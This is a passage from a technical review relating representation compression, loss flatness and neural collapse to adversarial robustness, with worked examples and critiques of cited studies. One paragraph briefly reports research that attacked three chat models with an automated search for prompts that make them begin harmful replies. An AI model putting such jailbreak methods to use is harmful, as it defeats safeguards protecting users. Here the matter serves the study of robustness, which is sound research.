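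Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the dimension estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over directions. They divided the covariance eigenvalues by their sum and computed the entropy of the resulting proportions. In the language models and several image classifiers, this entropy rose and fell across layers much as the estimated dimension did. The participation ratio measures nearly the same thing, since it is the exponential of another standard entropy of the same proportions. Their suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 2019 results for VGG-16, where the number of principal components had a similar profile before and after training and only the TwoNN estimates differed.

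The participation ratio is higher in the last layer than in the first in some language models and lower in others. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measured it on 2,000 news items in 15 models that generate text, with up to 3 billion parameters. The ratio was higher in the last layer in all 15, where it ranged from 4.2 in the largest GPT-2 model to 40.7 in the smallest OPT model. It was lower in the last layer in eight models of another type, which Yadav trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Deeper layers therefore use fewer dimensions in many trained classifiers, but this is not a general property of deep networks.

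### Neural collapse

In classifiers, the late fall in dimension can end in a regular arrangement that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 as neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means end up equally far from their common centre and from one another. Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

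This symmetry determines the angles between the class means. The C class means add up to zero when measured from their common centre. If each has length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the dot product of one mean with the sum of all of them is 1 + (C − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(C − 1). With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees.

Neural collapse appears in what Papyan and colleagues call the terminal phase of training, when the network already classifies its training images correctly but the loss is still falling. The equal spacing also depends on the classes having similar numbers of training examples. Collapse also requires a network that can discard differences within a class. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues note in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) that reversible networks, whose inputs can be reconstructed from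 their hidden layers, have little capacity for neural collapse but still reach state-of-the-art accuracy on new data, so collapse is not necessary for high accuracy.

Under complete collapse with C classes, the covariance has C − 1 equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is C − 1, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. The intrinsic dimension is zero, because only C distinct points remain. If a little spread remains within each class, TwoNN measures the dimension of that spread, no matter how small the spread is. A network close to collapse on CIFAR-10 could therefore have a participation ratio near 9 and almost any TwoNN estimate.

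Neural collapse describes how the last hidden layer represents unaltered images, so it does not limit how far an adversarial perturbation can move those representations.

### The dispute over the information bottleneck

A layer can also compress its input by keeping little information about it. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good representation T of the input X has high mutual information with the label Y and low mutual information with X. In *Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network first fits the labels and then enters a longer compression phase, which reduces the information that its layers keep about the input. They attributed this compression to stochastic gradient descent and proposed that compression explains why networks generalise.

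Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers. If the input varies continuously and the network adds no noise, this quantity is typically infinite, because a hidden layer can carry infinitely many digits of information about the input. To get a finite number, they divided the range of each unit's activation into bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

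Binning makes saturation look like a loss of information. Suppose a single unit computes tanh(wx), with inputs x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and its output range is divided into 30 equal bins. At w = 1, the outputs cover most of the bins, and the bin number carries about 4.5 bits of information. At w = 100, 98% of the outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the bin number carries about 1.2 bits. The binned estimate therefore falls as the weights grow during training, even though each exact output still determines its input and the unit has lost no information.

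Saxe and colleagues, in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), found that the compression phase depends on the activation function. It appeared in networks of tanh units, which saturate at both ends, but generally not in networks of ReLU units, which have no upper limit. Saxe and colleagues disputed that compression explains generalisation, since ReLU networks also generalise well. Saturation would lower binned estimates for Nayebi and Ganguli's networks in the same way.

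Goldfeld and colleagues, in *Estimating information flow in deep neural networks* (2019), made the mutual information finite by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every unit. The noise makes representations hard to tell apart if they are closer together than its width. Mutual information should therefore fall when training pulls the representations of one class into a tight cluster, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that it did. On this account, the compression that earlier studies had observed was largely a change in geometry.

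### Tight clusters can carry more information

If clustering caused the loss of information, networks with tighter clusters should keep less information about their inputs. Adilova and colleagues tested this on about 500 trained networks of eight architectures, mostly image classifiers. To measure clustering, they divided the variance within each class by the squared distance between class means and averaged the result over pairs of classes. Low values mean tight, well-separated clusters.

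Half of the set-ups used networks that add noise to one layer and learn how much to add. Their training loss balances accuracy against the information the layer keeps, with a weight β on accuracy. Across these networks, the rank correlation between the clustering measure and the mutual information was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data. The other set-ups multiplied the activations by random noise of fixed strength and had a correlation of −0.46. A negative correlation means tighter clusters tended to come with more information, the opposite of what the clustering account suggests.

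This is possible because the information depends on the spread of the representations relative to the noise, while the clustering measure depends on their total variance. In a simple Gaussian model with within-class variance s² and noise variance n², each dimension carries ½ log₂(1 + s²/n²) bits about which member of the class the input was. With s² = 1 and n² = 1, the total variance is 2 and each dimension carries 0.5 bits. With s² = 0.01 and n² = 0.0001, the total variance is about 200 times smaller, but each dimension carries 3.3 bits.

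The correlations do not show that clustering itself preserves information. In the networks that learn their noise, raising β increased the information (rank correlation 0.76 on training data) and tightened the clusters (correlation −0.99 between β and the clustering measure). If β drove both quantities and nothing else connected them, we would expect the correlation between information and the clustering measure to be 0.76 × −0.99 = −0.75, which is what Adilova and colleagues found. Because β determines the clustering almost completely, we cannot separate its effect on the information from that of clustering in this experiment.

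The networks with fixed noise come closer to a direct test, because Adilova and colleagues varied a loss term that acts on the clustering itself. The correlation was weaker and changed sign across three sets of these networks with different training settings (−0.54, 0.27 and 0.37). Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a network generalises influences both quantities, but they leave this for future work. They also warn that estimates of mutual information in many dimensions depend strongly on the estimator.

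So a low mutual information cannot stand in for tight clusters, or the reverse.

### Does lower dimension make a network more accurate?

Ansuini and colleagues found that ImageNet networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer were more accurate. Yadav measured dimension with the participation ratio and found the opposite across 52 ImageNet networks. A higher ratio in the final representation went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of parameters. In the eight sentiment classifiers, a higher ratio went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96.

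Neural collapse may explain why Yadav's results have opposite signs in the two tasks. Complete collapse would give a participation ratio of 1 for the two sentiment classes and up to 999 for the ImageNet classes. As networks separate their classes better, the ratio may therefore fall towards 1 on sentiment and rise towards 999 on ImageNet. The most accurate sentiment classifier had a ratio of 1.27 and the least accurate had 4.43. The conflict with the 2019 result may come from the use of different measures, since a curved arrangement of classes can have a high participation ratio and a low intrinsic dimension.

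Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between "compression" and representation quality across the 15 text-generating models. Compression is defined as the logarithm of the last layer's participation ratio divided by the first layer's, and quality is defined as the last layer's participation ratio. The published values imply that the first layer's ratio lies between about 2 and 4 in every model, so compression and quality are almost bound to rise together. Recomputing the correlation from those values gives about 0.93. Neither quantity measures how well the models perform a task.

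Yadav also makes a causal claim, that degrading the geometry lowers accuracy. To test it, he added random noise to the last hidden layer of three trained CIFAR-10 networks and measured the participation ratio and the accuracy at several noise levels. Over 21 measurements, the change in the ratio and the change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. At the highest noise level the results were:

| Network | Participation ratio without noise | With noise | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
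|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9.8 | 229 | −1.5 |
| ResNet34 | 9.2 | 226 | −1.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 10.0 | 676 | −75.7 |

The ResNets lost very little accuracy although their participation ratio grew more than twentyfold. At ResNet18's rate of loss, DenseNet121 would have lost about 5 points, not 76. Something other than dimension must account for most of DenseNet121's loss. Its large values also strongly influence the pooled correlation. Yadav suggests that the noise spread through DenseNet's many shortcut connections, but those connections come before the layer that received the noise.

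Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every unit also raises the participation ratio, because it adds σ² to every eigenvalue and so makes the eigenvalues more equal. Suppose that a 512-unit layer has nine eigenvalues of 3.6, a value chosen to match the ResNet18 result at σ = 0.6, and that the rest are zero. The participation ratio would then be 12 at σ = 0.1 and 49 at σ = 0.3. The measured values were 13 and 56, so the noise alone is enough to explain the rise in dimension.

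Noise lowers accuracy separately, by changing which logit is largest. In a ResNet18, a single linear layer maps the 512 dimensions of the last hidden layer to ten logits. The prediction depends only on the differences between these logits, which respond to at most nine of the 512 directions. Noise confined to the other 503 directions could not change any prediction, but in the simple model above it would still raise the participation ratio from 9 to about 250. Noise confined to the nine sensitive directions could ruin accuracy while leaving the ratio at 9. Yadav did not run either experiment, but the algebra shows that a higher participation ratio in this layer does not by itself reduce accuracy.

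The problem remains with other kinds of noise, because they all change the dimension and the logits together. Yadav tried four kinds on ResNet18 and found correlations between −0.91 and −0.99. But at similar participation ratios of 51 to 56, setting random activations to zero caused a loss of 0.86 points, while the other three kinds caused losses of only 0.41 to 0.49 points.

Yadav lowered the dimension by keeping only the layer's leading principal components. In ResNet18, keeping 16 or nine of the 512 components barely changed accuracy, but keeping eight reduced it by about 3 points. If lowering the dimension improved accuracy, at least one of these reductions should have produced a clear gain. The drop in accuracy below nine components fits neural collapse, in which ten equally spaced class means need nine dimensions.

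## Does a flat minimum produce a compressed and robust network?

A minimum is flat if the loss changes little when the weights change slightly, but an attacker changes the input. The two kinds of change are related because a network's first layer multiplies its weights by the input. A small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to those weights, so a network that tolerates the weight change also tolerates the input change.

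### From weights to inputs

Let W be the weight matrix of a fully connected first layer, so that an input x gives h = Wx. If the input changes by δ, h changes by Wδ. Keeping the input fixed and changing the weights by

ΔW = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

has exactly the same effect, because ΔW x = Wδ. The size of ΔW, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W.

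Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this structure to bound a network's sensitivity to its input. They assume that the network has a single output f, that the loss is half the average squared error, and that the network fits its training data perfectly. The derivation has five steps:

1. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to h. The gradient with respect to W is then gxᵀ, which has size ‖g‖‖x‖.
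2. The gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg, which has length at most ‖W‖‖g‖.
3. Combining the two gives ‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_W f‖.
4. The second derivatives of the loss contain products of first derivatives of f, plus terms proportional to the errors. At a perfect fit the errors are zero, so the sharpness S, the trace of the loss Hessian, equals the average of ‖∇_θ f‖² over the training inputs, where θ stands for all the weights.
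5. W is only part of θ, so ‖∇_W f‖² is at most ‖∇_θ f‖².

Together these steps give

average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) × S

The left side is the average squared slope of the output at the training inputs. A flat minimum keeps it small unless the first layer's weights are large or some input has a very small norm.

Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network (VGG-11) on CIFAR-10, using many learning rates and batch sizes for each. The sizes of the trained networks' weight gradients and input gradients were strongly correlated. Both were small after training with large learning rates or small batches, which make it harder for stochastic gradient descent to settle in a sharp minimum.

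### How loose the inequality can be

Take a network with one linear hidden unit, f(x) = a(w·x), with w = (3, 4) and a = 1. At x = (0.6, 0.8) the output is 5 and its slope is also 5. Dividing w by a constant c and multiplying a by c leaves the output unchanged for every input, but it changes the sharpness:

| c² | Sharpness S | ‖W‖² | Upper bound on squared slope | Actual squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
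| 1 | 26 | 25 | 650 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 100.25 | 0.25 | 25.06 | 25 |

The three versions compute the same function, so they have the same adversarial examples, although their sharpness varies by a factor of ten. The sharpest version has the tightest bound. The first three steps of the derivation introduce no looseness here, since the gradient for the first layer alone gives exactly 25 in every row. The bound is loose because the fifth step adds the sensitivity to the other weights.

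The derivation also treats every entry of W as a separate weight. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position, and the inequality can then fail. Suppose a network multiplies two pixels by a shared weight k and computes a₁kx₁ + a₂kx₂, with k = 1, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. At x = (1, 1) its squared slope is 2. Changing k does not change the output because the two terms cancel, so the sharpness is also 2 and comes only from a₁ and a₂. The factor ‖W‖²/‖x‖² is ½, which gives an upper bound of 1, below the true squared slope of 2. For convolutional networks, the evidence linking flatness to input sensitivity therefore comes more from experiments than from this proof.

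### Volume, sensitivity and local dimension

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended the inequality to networks with several outputs. They argue that sharpness measures local compression more directly than it measures how well a network generalises. They use two measures of compression, both computed from the Jacobian of the outputs and averaged over inputs:

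- The local volumetric ratio is the product of the singular values, the same kind of volume element that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues computed for hidden layers.
- The maximum local sensitivity is the largest singular value.

The toy Jacobian from the start, with singular values 2 and 0.1, has a volumetric ratio of 0.2 and a maximum sensitivity of 2. It shrinks areas to a fifth of their size, but an attacker can still perturb the input in the direction where it doubles the perturbation's length. Maximum sensitivity is therefore the more relevant measure for robustness.

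Chen and colleagues prove that

maximum local sensitivity ≤ ‖W‖ × √(average of 1/‖xᵢ‖²) × √S

They still assume squared error and near-zero training loss. Averaging over the inputs improves on using the shortest one. If 999 images have length 10 and one has length 1, the new bound is about 9.5 times lower. The bound on the volumetric ratio is much weaker. With ten outputs and 100 inputs of equal length, the number of inputs alone contributes a factor of 10⁹.

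They also define network-wide versions, which add up the output's sensitivity to the input of every layer, not just the first. The bounds for these versions use all the weight matrices and so avoid the loss in the fifth step.

To test the bounds, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and tracked the measures during training, using 100 images and averaging over five random starts. Once the training loss was close to zero, sharpness, volume and both sensitivity measures fell together, and higher learning rates led to lower values. At a batch size of 32, sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 steps while the volume continued to shrink, so something besides falling sharpness must also compress the volume.

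They then trained 100 VGG-11 networks and 100 LeNets (small convolutional networks) on CIFAR-10, and 100 four-layer fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST. In all three kinds of network, sharpness correlated positively with every compression measure, and more strongly than it did with the gap between training and test performance. The network-wide sensitivity also correlated positively with its bound in all three. But in the fully connected networks, the maximum local sensitivity correlated negatively with its bound. This correlation was positive when the bound used only the gradient for the first layer's weights, which fits the pattern in the table above.

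Network-wide sensitivity is imperfect evidence of robustness because it includes sensitivity to hidden activations, which an attacker cannot change directly. In the network with one hidden unit, it equals 5 + c, so it rises from 7.2 to 15 between the last two rows of the table, along with the sharpness, although the function stays the same. Some of its correlation with sharpness could come from this shared dependence on scale. Chen and colleagues discuss versions of sharpness that do not change when the layers are rescaled. One multiplies each layer's weight norm by the square root of that layer's sharpness and sums the results, which gives 10 in every row of the table.

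Most of their bounds apply to the network's output, although the title refers to compressed representations. Their bound on the last hidden layer requires at least as many classes as that layer has units. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 has far more units than classes, so its last hidden layer could expand in directions that don't affect the logits, and we couldn't detect this from the sharpness. The condition is easier to meet in language models, where every word or word fragment in the vocabulary is a class.

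Sharpness does not bound the local dimensionality. This is the participation ratio of the squared singular values at a single input, whereas the representation dimension of the previous section describes a whole dataset. The ratio depends only on how evenly the sensitivity is spread over directions. For singular values of 2 and 0.1, it is about 1.005. Dividing both values by ten reduces their squares by a factor of 100 but leaves the ratio unchanged. Singular values of 0.2 and 0.2 give a ratio of 2. In the VGG-11 experiments, the local dimensionality fell as the training loss approached zero, then changed in ways that sharpness could not explain. A flat minimum is therefore not evidence that a network is sensitive to few directions, which was half of Nayebi and Ganguli's claim.

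### Why cross-entropy makes confident networks look flat

Squared error has a constant second derivative with respect to the output, so the sharpness at a perfect fit depends only on the network's gradients. Most classifiers instead train on cross-entropy, whose second derivatives with respect to the logits form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ from the Fisher metric. This matrix approaches zero as the network becomes certain of any class.

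Large weights can therefore make a minimum look flat. In the two-class example, multiplying w by ten reduces the trace of the loss Hessian at x, which is p(1 − p)‖x‖², from 0.0066 to about 2 × 10⁻²² without moving the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Granziol to show that, in practice, networks trained with a penalty on large weights can be sharper than unpenalised ones and still generalise better.

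Chen and colleagues avoided this problem when they examined 181 pretrained vision transformers, image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models. The models had been trained on cross-entropy, but the researchers passed their logits through a sigmoid and computed sharpness for the squared error. To adjust for scale, they also perturbed each weight in proportion to its size and multiplied the sensitivity by the length of the input. Flatter models tended to be less sensitive, though some clusters were outliers, including the MobileViT models and two FastViT models. The correlation disappeared without the adjustments for scale.

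The sigmoid may have produced part of this trend. Large logits saturate the sigmoid, which lowers both the sharpness and the sensitivity without necessarily moving the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues did not attack any of their networks, so their correlations relate a slope in the weights to a slope in the input and do not directly measure robust accuracy.

### Flatness of the loss under attack

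Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared flatness with robustness in adversarially trained networks. They measured flatness by how much the robust loss, which is the cross-entropy on adversarial examples, rises when the weights change. They warn against expecting flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with robustness.

Their procedure changes the weights of each layer by up to a fixed fraction of that layer's norm, computes new adversarial examples for the changed network, and subtracts the original robust loss from the loss on those examples. The average-case version uses random weight changes of up to half the norm. The worst-case version searches jointly for the most harmful weight and input changes. It uses a much smaller limit on weight changes because the loss rises quickly even at 0.5% of the norm.

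The networks were CIFAR-10 classifiers, including networks trained with many variants of adversarial training and several models from RobustBench. The researchers used PGD with an l∞ limit of 8/255 to estimate robust loss, and AutoAttack to estimate robust accuracy. Networks with flatter robust loss generally had lower robust loss on test images, and the relationship was stronger for the average-case measure of flatness. In a ResNet-18 trained for 150 epochs, robustness on test images began to deteriorate soon after epoch 60, while robustness on training images continued to improve and the minimum became sharper.

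Measuring each change relative to the size of the weights matters because the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian depends on their scale. It was 1,990 in the baseline network, 505 after the researchers scaled the network up by a factor of two, and 7,936 after they scaled it down by the same factor, but the network's robustness stayed the same. They also found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness across networks.

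Their measure corrects for the scale of the weights but not the scale of the logits. If an adversarial example already fools a network, doubling all the logits roughly doubles the loss on that example, and a weight change then affects the loss about twice as much. Robust accuracy stays the same. Differences in confidence could therefore account for part of the correlation. Stutz and colleagues report that label smoothing and label noise, which discourage confident predictions, lowered the robust loss without a comparable improvement in robust error.

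This is still the best evidence for flatness, because it covers many training methods and uses a strong attack. But computing the measure requires attacking the network, and the evidence shows only that flatness and robustness occur together among adversarially trained networks. It does not show that a flat minimum of the ordinary loss protects a network.

### Adversarial examples in flat regions

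Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measured flatness at adversarial examples themselves. They used relative sharpness, which is the trace of the Hessian for the last layer's weights w, multiplied by the squared norm of those weights. For the cross-entropy at a single input it equals

‖w‖² × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × ‖φ‖²

where φ is the representation in the last hidden layer.

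They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacked them with ten steps of PGD at an l∞ limit of 8/255, and computed the relative sharpness after each step. On CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell to almost zero, while the loss kept increasing until it levelled off. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a very flat one. They call these flat regions of wrong predictions "uncanny valleys".

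The pattern follows from the formula. With two plausible classes, Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 0.02 when the correct class has probability 0.99, 0.5 when the classes tie, and 0.02 again when the wrong class has probability 0.99. The formula does not include the correct label, so relative sharpness can be just as low for a confident mistake as for a confident correct prediction. An attack that continues past the decision boundary moves from one flat region over a ridge into another, much as the lines between images did in Nayebi and Ganguli's plots. In the two-class example, relative sharpness at x equals the top eigenvalue of the input metric, 0.166.

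Adversarial training moved the flat regions further away. Walter and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4 networks with limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 20 steps at 12/255. Networks trained with small limits behaved like ordinary ones, except that the sharpness peaked later in the attack. For networks trained with limits above 5/255, the attack stayed in sharp regions throughout, and only a stronger attack, with 50 steps at 24/255, reached the flat ones.

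The adversarially trained networks were also sharper around the original images, the opposite of what we would expect if flatness in this sense made networks robust. Their lower confidence may be the reason. This result doesn't contradict Stutz and colleagues, who measured the loss on adversarial examples and changed the weights of every layer.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Walter and colleagues attacked three chat models with 7 billion parameters, using 100 prompts and an attack that searches for text that makes a model begin a harmful reply. Average sharpness rose and then slowly fell for Vicuna. The fall was less pronounced for Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. Each model still had some prompts that followed the pattern seen in images.

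### When flatness limits the rise in loss

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, apply the exchange between weights and inputs to the last layer instead of the first. Suppose that the layers before it stretch any input change by at most a factor L, and that the representation φ has length at least r. An input change of length δ then has the same effect as changing the last layer's weights by a relative amount of at most Lδ/r. If the loss has zero gradient at the original weights, it can rise by at most

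L²δ²κ / (2r²) + kmL⁶δ³ / (24r³)

where κ is the relative sharpness, k the number of classes and m the number of units in the last hidden layer. The first term comes from the curvature of the loss, and the second covers everything beyond it.

Even when κ is zero, the second term remains. The distance within which the loss is guaranteed to rise by less than ε therefore does not grow without limit as the minimum gets flatter. It levels off at

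(r/L) × (24ε / (kmL³))^(1/3)

This distance is proportional to 1/L², so multiplying L by ten makes it 100 times smaller. Flatness in the last layer cannot make up for earlier layers that amplify small changes.

The assumption of zero gradient is also a problem, because the cross-entropy never reaches its minimum on an individual image. When the correct class has a probability of 0.993 in the two-class example, lowering its logit lead by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00067 through the gradient and by only 0.00003 through the curvature. For small perturbations, the gradient term, which the bound leaves out, can therefore be larger than the curvature term. Walter and colleagues do say they don't intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

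To test the theory, they multiplied the last layer's weights in trained networks by constants from 0.25 to 50. Larger constants make the network more confident and therefore flatter. Their main results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a deliberately weak attack, PGD with 25 steps and an l2 limit of 0.025. The original network had 90.33% robust accuracy against this attack. As the constant grew, the loss along the attack's path rose less for most images. At a constant of 50, the loss stayed almost flat for part of the path and then rose sharply.

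Except for the effect of any unscaled bias terms, all these networks make the same predictions and have the same robust accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that flatness controls how the loss rises, not that it protects the prediction. Suppose an attack reduces the correct class's lead in logits from 5 to 3. The loss rises by 0.042 in the original network and by about 10⁻¹³ if the logits are ten times larger. If the attack continues until the wrong class leads by 1 in the original network, the loss reaches 1.3 there and 10 in the scaled network. With very large weights, the loss starts to rise noticeably only at the decision boundary.

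Within the original network, images with lower relative sharpness had wider flat regions around them along the attack's path, so flatness can help rank a single network's images by how easily an attack reaches the boundary, much as confidence would. It is less suited to comparing networks whose logits have different scales. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives robustness only within a radius too small to prevent attacks from changing predictions.

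### Why the guarantee is local

A flat minimum can limit the average slope of the output at the training images if the network fits them almost perfectly under squared error and the first layer's weights are not too large. This does not guarantee robust accuracy, for two reasons.

The first is the distance an attacker can move. In a network with a fully connected first layer, any change to the input has exactly the same effect as some change to the first-layer weights W, whatever the size of the change and whatever the loss. So if the network classifies x correctly under every change to W of size up to ρ, it also assigns the same class to every input within ρ‖x‖/‖W‖ of x. An evenly grey CIFAR-10 image at half brightness has an l2 length of 27.7, so covering the standard l2 limit of 0.5 requires ρ to be only 1.8% of ‖W‖.

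Flatness over a region of that size would guarantee robustness, but the Hessian describes the loss only at the minimum. If a network has an adversarial example within the limit, some change of at most 1.8% to its first-layer weights also makes it misclassify the original image, however small the sharpness is. Ma and Ying extend their bound to a neighbourhood of each training image by assuming that the output's gradient with respect to the weights cannot grow too much when the weights change slightly. A network that is flat around its data but steep slightly farther away satisfies this assumption only with a very large constant, which makes the bound weak.

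The second gap is between training and test images. In one of their VGG-11 experiments, Chen and colleagues also measured sharpness and sensitivity on test images. Both rose during training, although they fell on the training images, and sharpness was highest on the test images that the network misclassified. Researchers measure robust accuracy on test images, so a minimum that is flat for the training data may not even limit the slope at those images.

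## Does sensitivity to few directions protect a network or expose it?

A network sensitive to few input directions can still be vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one direction that works. If training concentrates the same total weight in fewer directions, the network becomes more sensitive along each of them. Nayebi and Ganguli thought instead that such a network would be robust because an attacker would have fewer directions to exploit.

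The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix could have a Frobenius norm of 10. If all 100 singular values are equal, each is 1, since 100 × 1² = 10². If only four are non-zero and they are equal, each is 5, since 4 × 5² = 10². An attacker who can change the layer's input by a length of 0.1 can change its output by 0.1 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second.

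Concentrating the sensitivity in four directions does not increase the average effect of random noise. A random input change of length 0.1 rarely lines up with those directions, so the output change has an average squared length of 0.01 in both cases.

### A definition of compressibility

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether concentration makes networks more vulnerable. They call a vector (q, k, ε)-compressible if setting all but its k largest entries to zero changes it by at most a fraction ε of its size, measured in the lq norm. They apply this definition to two vectors that describe a weight matrix:

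- If the vector of singular values is compressible, a low-rank matrix can approximate the weights. This is spectral compressibility.
- If the vector of the rows' l1 norms is compressible, a few neurons hold most of the weight and the others can be removed. This is neuron compressibility.

The spread β measures how unequal the k largest entries are. The kth largest entry is 1 − β times the largest. For example, with k = 2, keeping only the two largest entries removes a seventh of the l1 norm from both (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1), but β is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second.

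Multiplying all the weights by ten changes neither ε nor β. The bound on a layer's sensitivity therefore separates structure from scale:

largest singular value ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × √h/k × Frobenius norm

where h is the number of rows and columns. For the matrix with 100 equal singular values the bound is 1, which is exact. For the matrix with four, it is 25, although the true value is 5 and no singular value can exceed the Frobenius norm of 10. An upper bound that rises with compression doesn't show that the sensitivity itself rises. The lower bound in the paper's appendix does:

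largest singular value ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) × Frobenius norm

This gives exactly 5 for the matrix with four singular values. It is informative only if ε is below 1/√h, which is 0.1 for this matrix, so the compression has to be nearly complete.

For a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' upper bounds together and then correct for alignment, because a direction that one layer amplifies has no effect if the next layer is insensitive to it. In a two-class problem, the result is an upper bound on how much an attack can raise the loss. They tested this bound on networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, trained to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and varied the rank of the layers. The bound correlated strongly with the robustness gap (the rise in loss under attack), at 0.947, but was about ten times too large. The correlation comes from one small family of networks and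 is for loss, not robust accuracy.

### Compressible networks under attack

Barsbey and colleagues isolated the effect of concentration by training networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They added α times the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the training loss. This penalty pushes many singular values towards zero but also shrinks the weights, so they rescaled the hidden layer's matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm at every step. As α increased, they could remove more singular values without losing accuracy on unaltered images, but robust accuracy fell sharply.

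As the concentration argument predicts, the perturbations also lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and changed the hidden representation by a larger fraction of its length. This fraction is more informative than the absolute change because it accounts for how strongly the layer responds to the image itself.

In similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, attacks still found the sensitive directions when there were fewer of them. Attacks on 100 images used all 20 leading directions in the network trained without a penalty, but only a few of them in the compressible network. In one example, PGD converged on the strongest direction within six steps. Another attack, which used only the logits and estimated gradients from random changes to the image, also converged on the strong directions after about 200 steps.

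Barsbey and colleagues attacked larger networks mostly with AutoPGD, the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell as compressibility rose in fully connected networks with a fixed weight norm and in ResNet18s, all trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the ResNet18s with ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm, and added a sparsity penalty that does not depend on the scale of the weights. The ResNet18 results were similar under the full AutoAttack and under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain why the less compressible networks looked more robust.

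They also fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on SVHN (a set of photographs of house numbers), with a penalty that favours removing whole neurons. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the robust accuracy.

| Penalty strength | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Swin Transformer, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0%, 38.3% | 88.9%, 38.4% |
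| 0.005 | 92.1%, 36.9% | 88.7%, 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3%, 21.9% | 88.0%, 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3%, 12.3% | 88.1%, 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9%, 11.1% | 87.5%, 8.3% |

The Swin Transformer lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of accuracy on unaltered images, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the result. The l∞ limit was 2/255, a quarter of the standard one, because networks without adversarial training have almost no robust accuracy at larger limits. In another experiment, a vision transformer trained without adversarial examples scored 11.1% at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255.

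Robust accuracy also fell with increasing sparsity in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at several levels of sparsity on captioned photographs, then had it classify ImageNet photographs without training it on the ImageNet classes.

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but compressible networks remained less robust than others trained in the same way. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. When a ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-100 and frozen, and only a new output layer was fitted for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower if the frozen part was compressible.

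An adversarially trained, compressible ResNet18 did not match the robust accuracy of an ordinary, unpruned one at any level of pruning. But when both networks lost many filters, the compressible one kept considerably more of its robust accuracy. Someone who has to prune heavily may therefore still want to train for compressibility.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many images. If the same few directions dominate a network's response to every image, we expect one change along those directions to fool it on many of them.

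Barsbey and colleagues tested this with two sets of fully connected networks. They increased neuron compressibility at a fixed Frobenius norm in one set, and increased the norm without a sparsity penalty in the other. Robust accuracy against ordinary attacks fell in both sets, but only the compressible networks also became vulnerable to universal perturbations. The results were similar for ResNet18s. Training ResNet18s on universal perturbations made the dominant filters more equal in size than training on ordinary adversarial examples did.

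The universal perturbations came from a method based on FGSM, so a stronger search might also find them for the networks with large norms. The effect of the norm itself is harder to interpret. Because these networks have ReLUs and no biases, rescaling a layer leaves every prediction unchanged, so a larger norm can reduce robust accuracy only by changing what the network learns during training.

### Sparse rows and few rows

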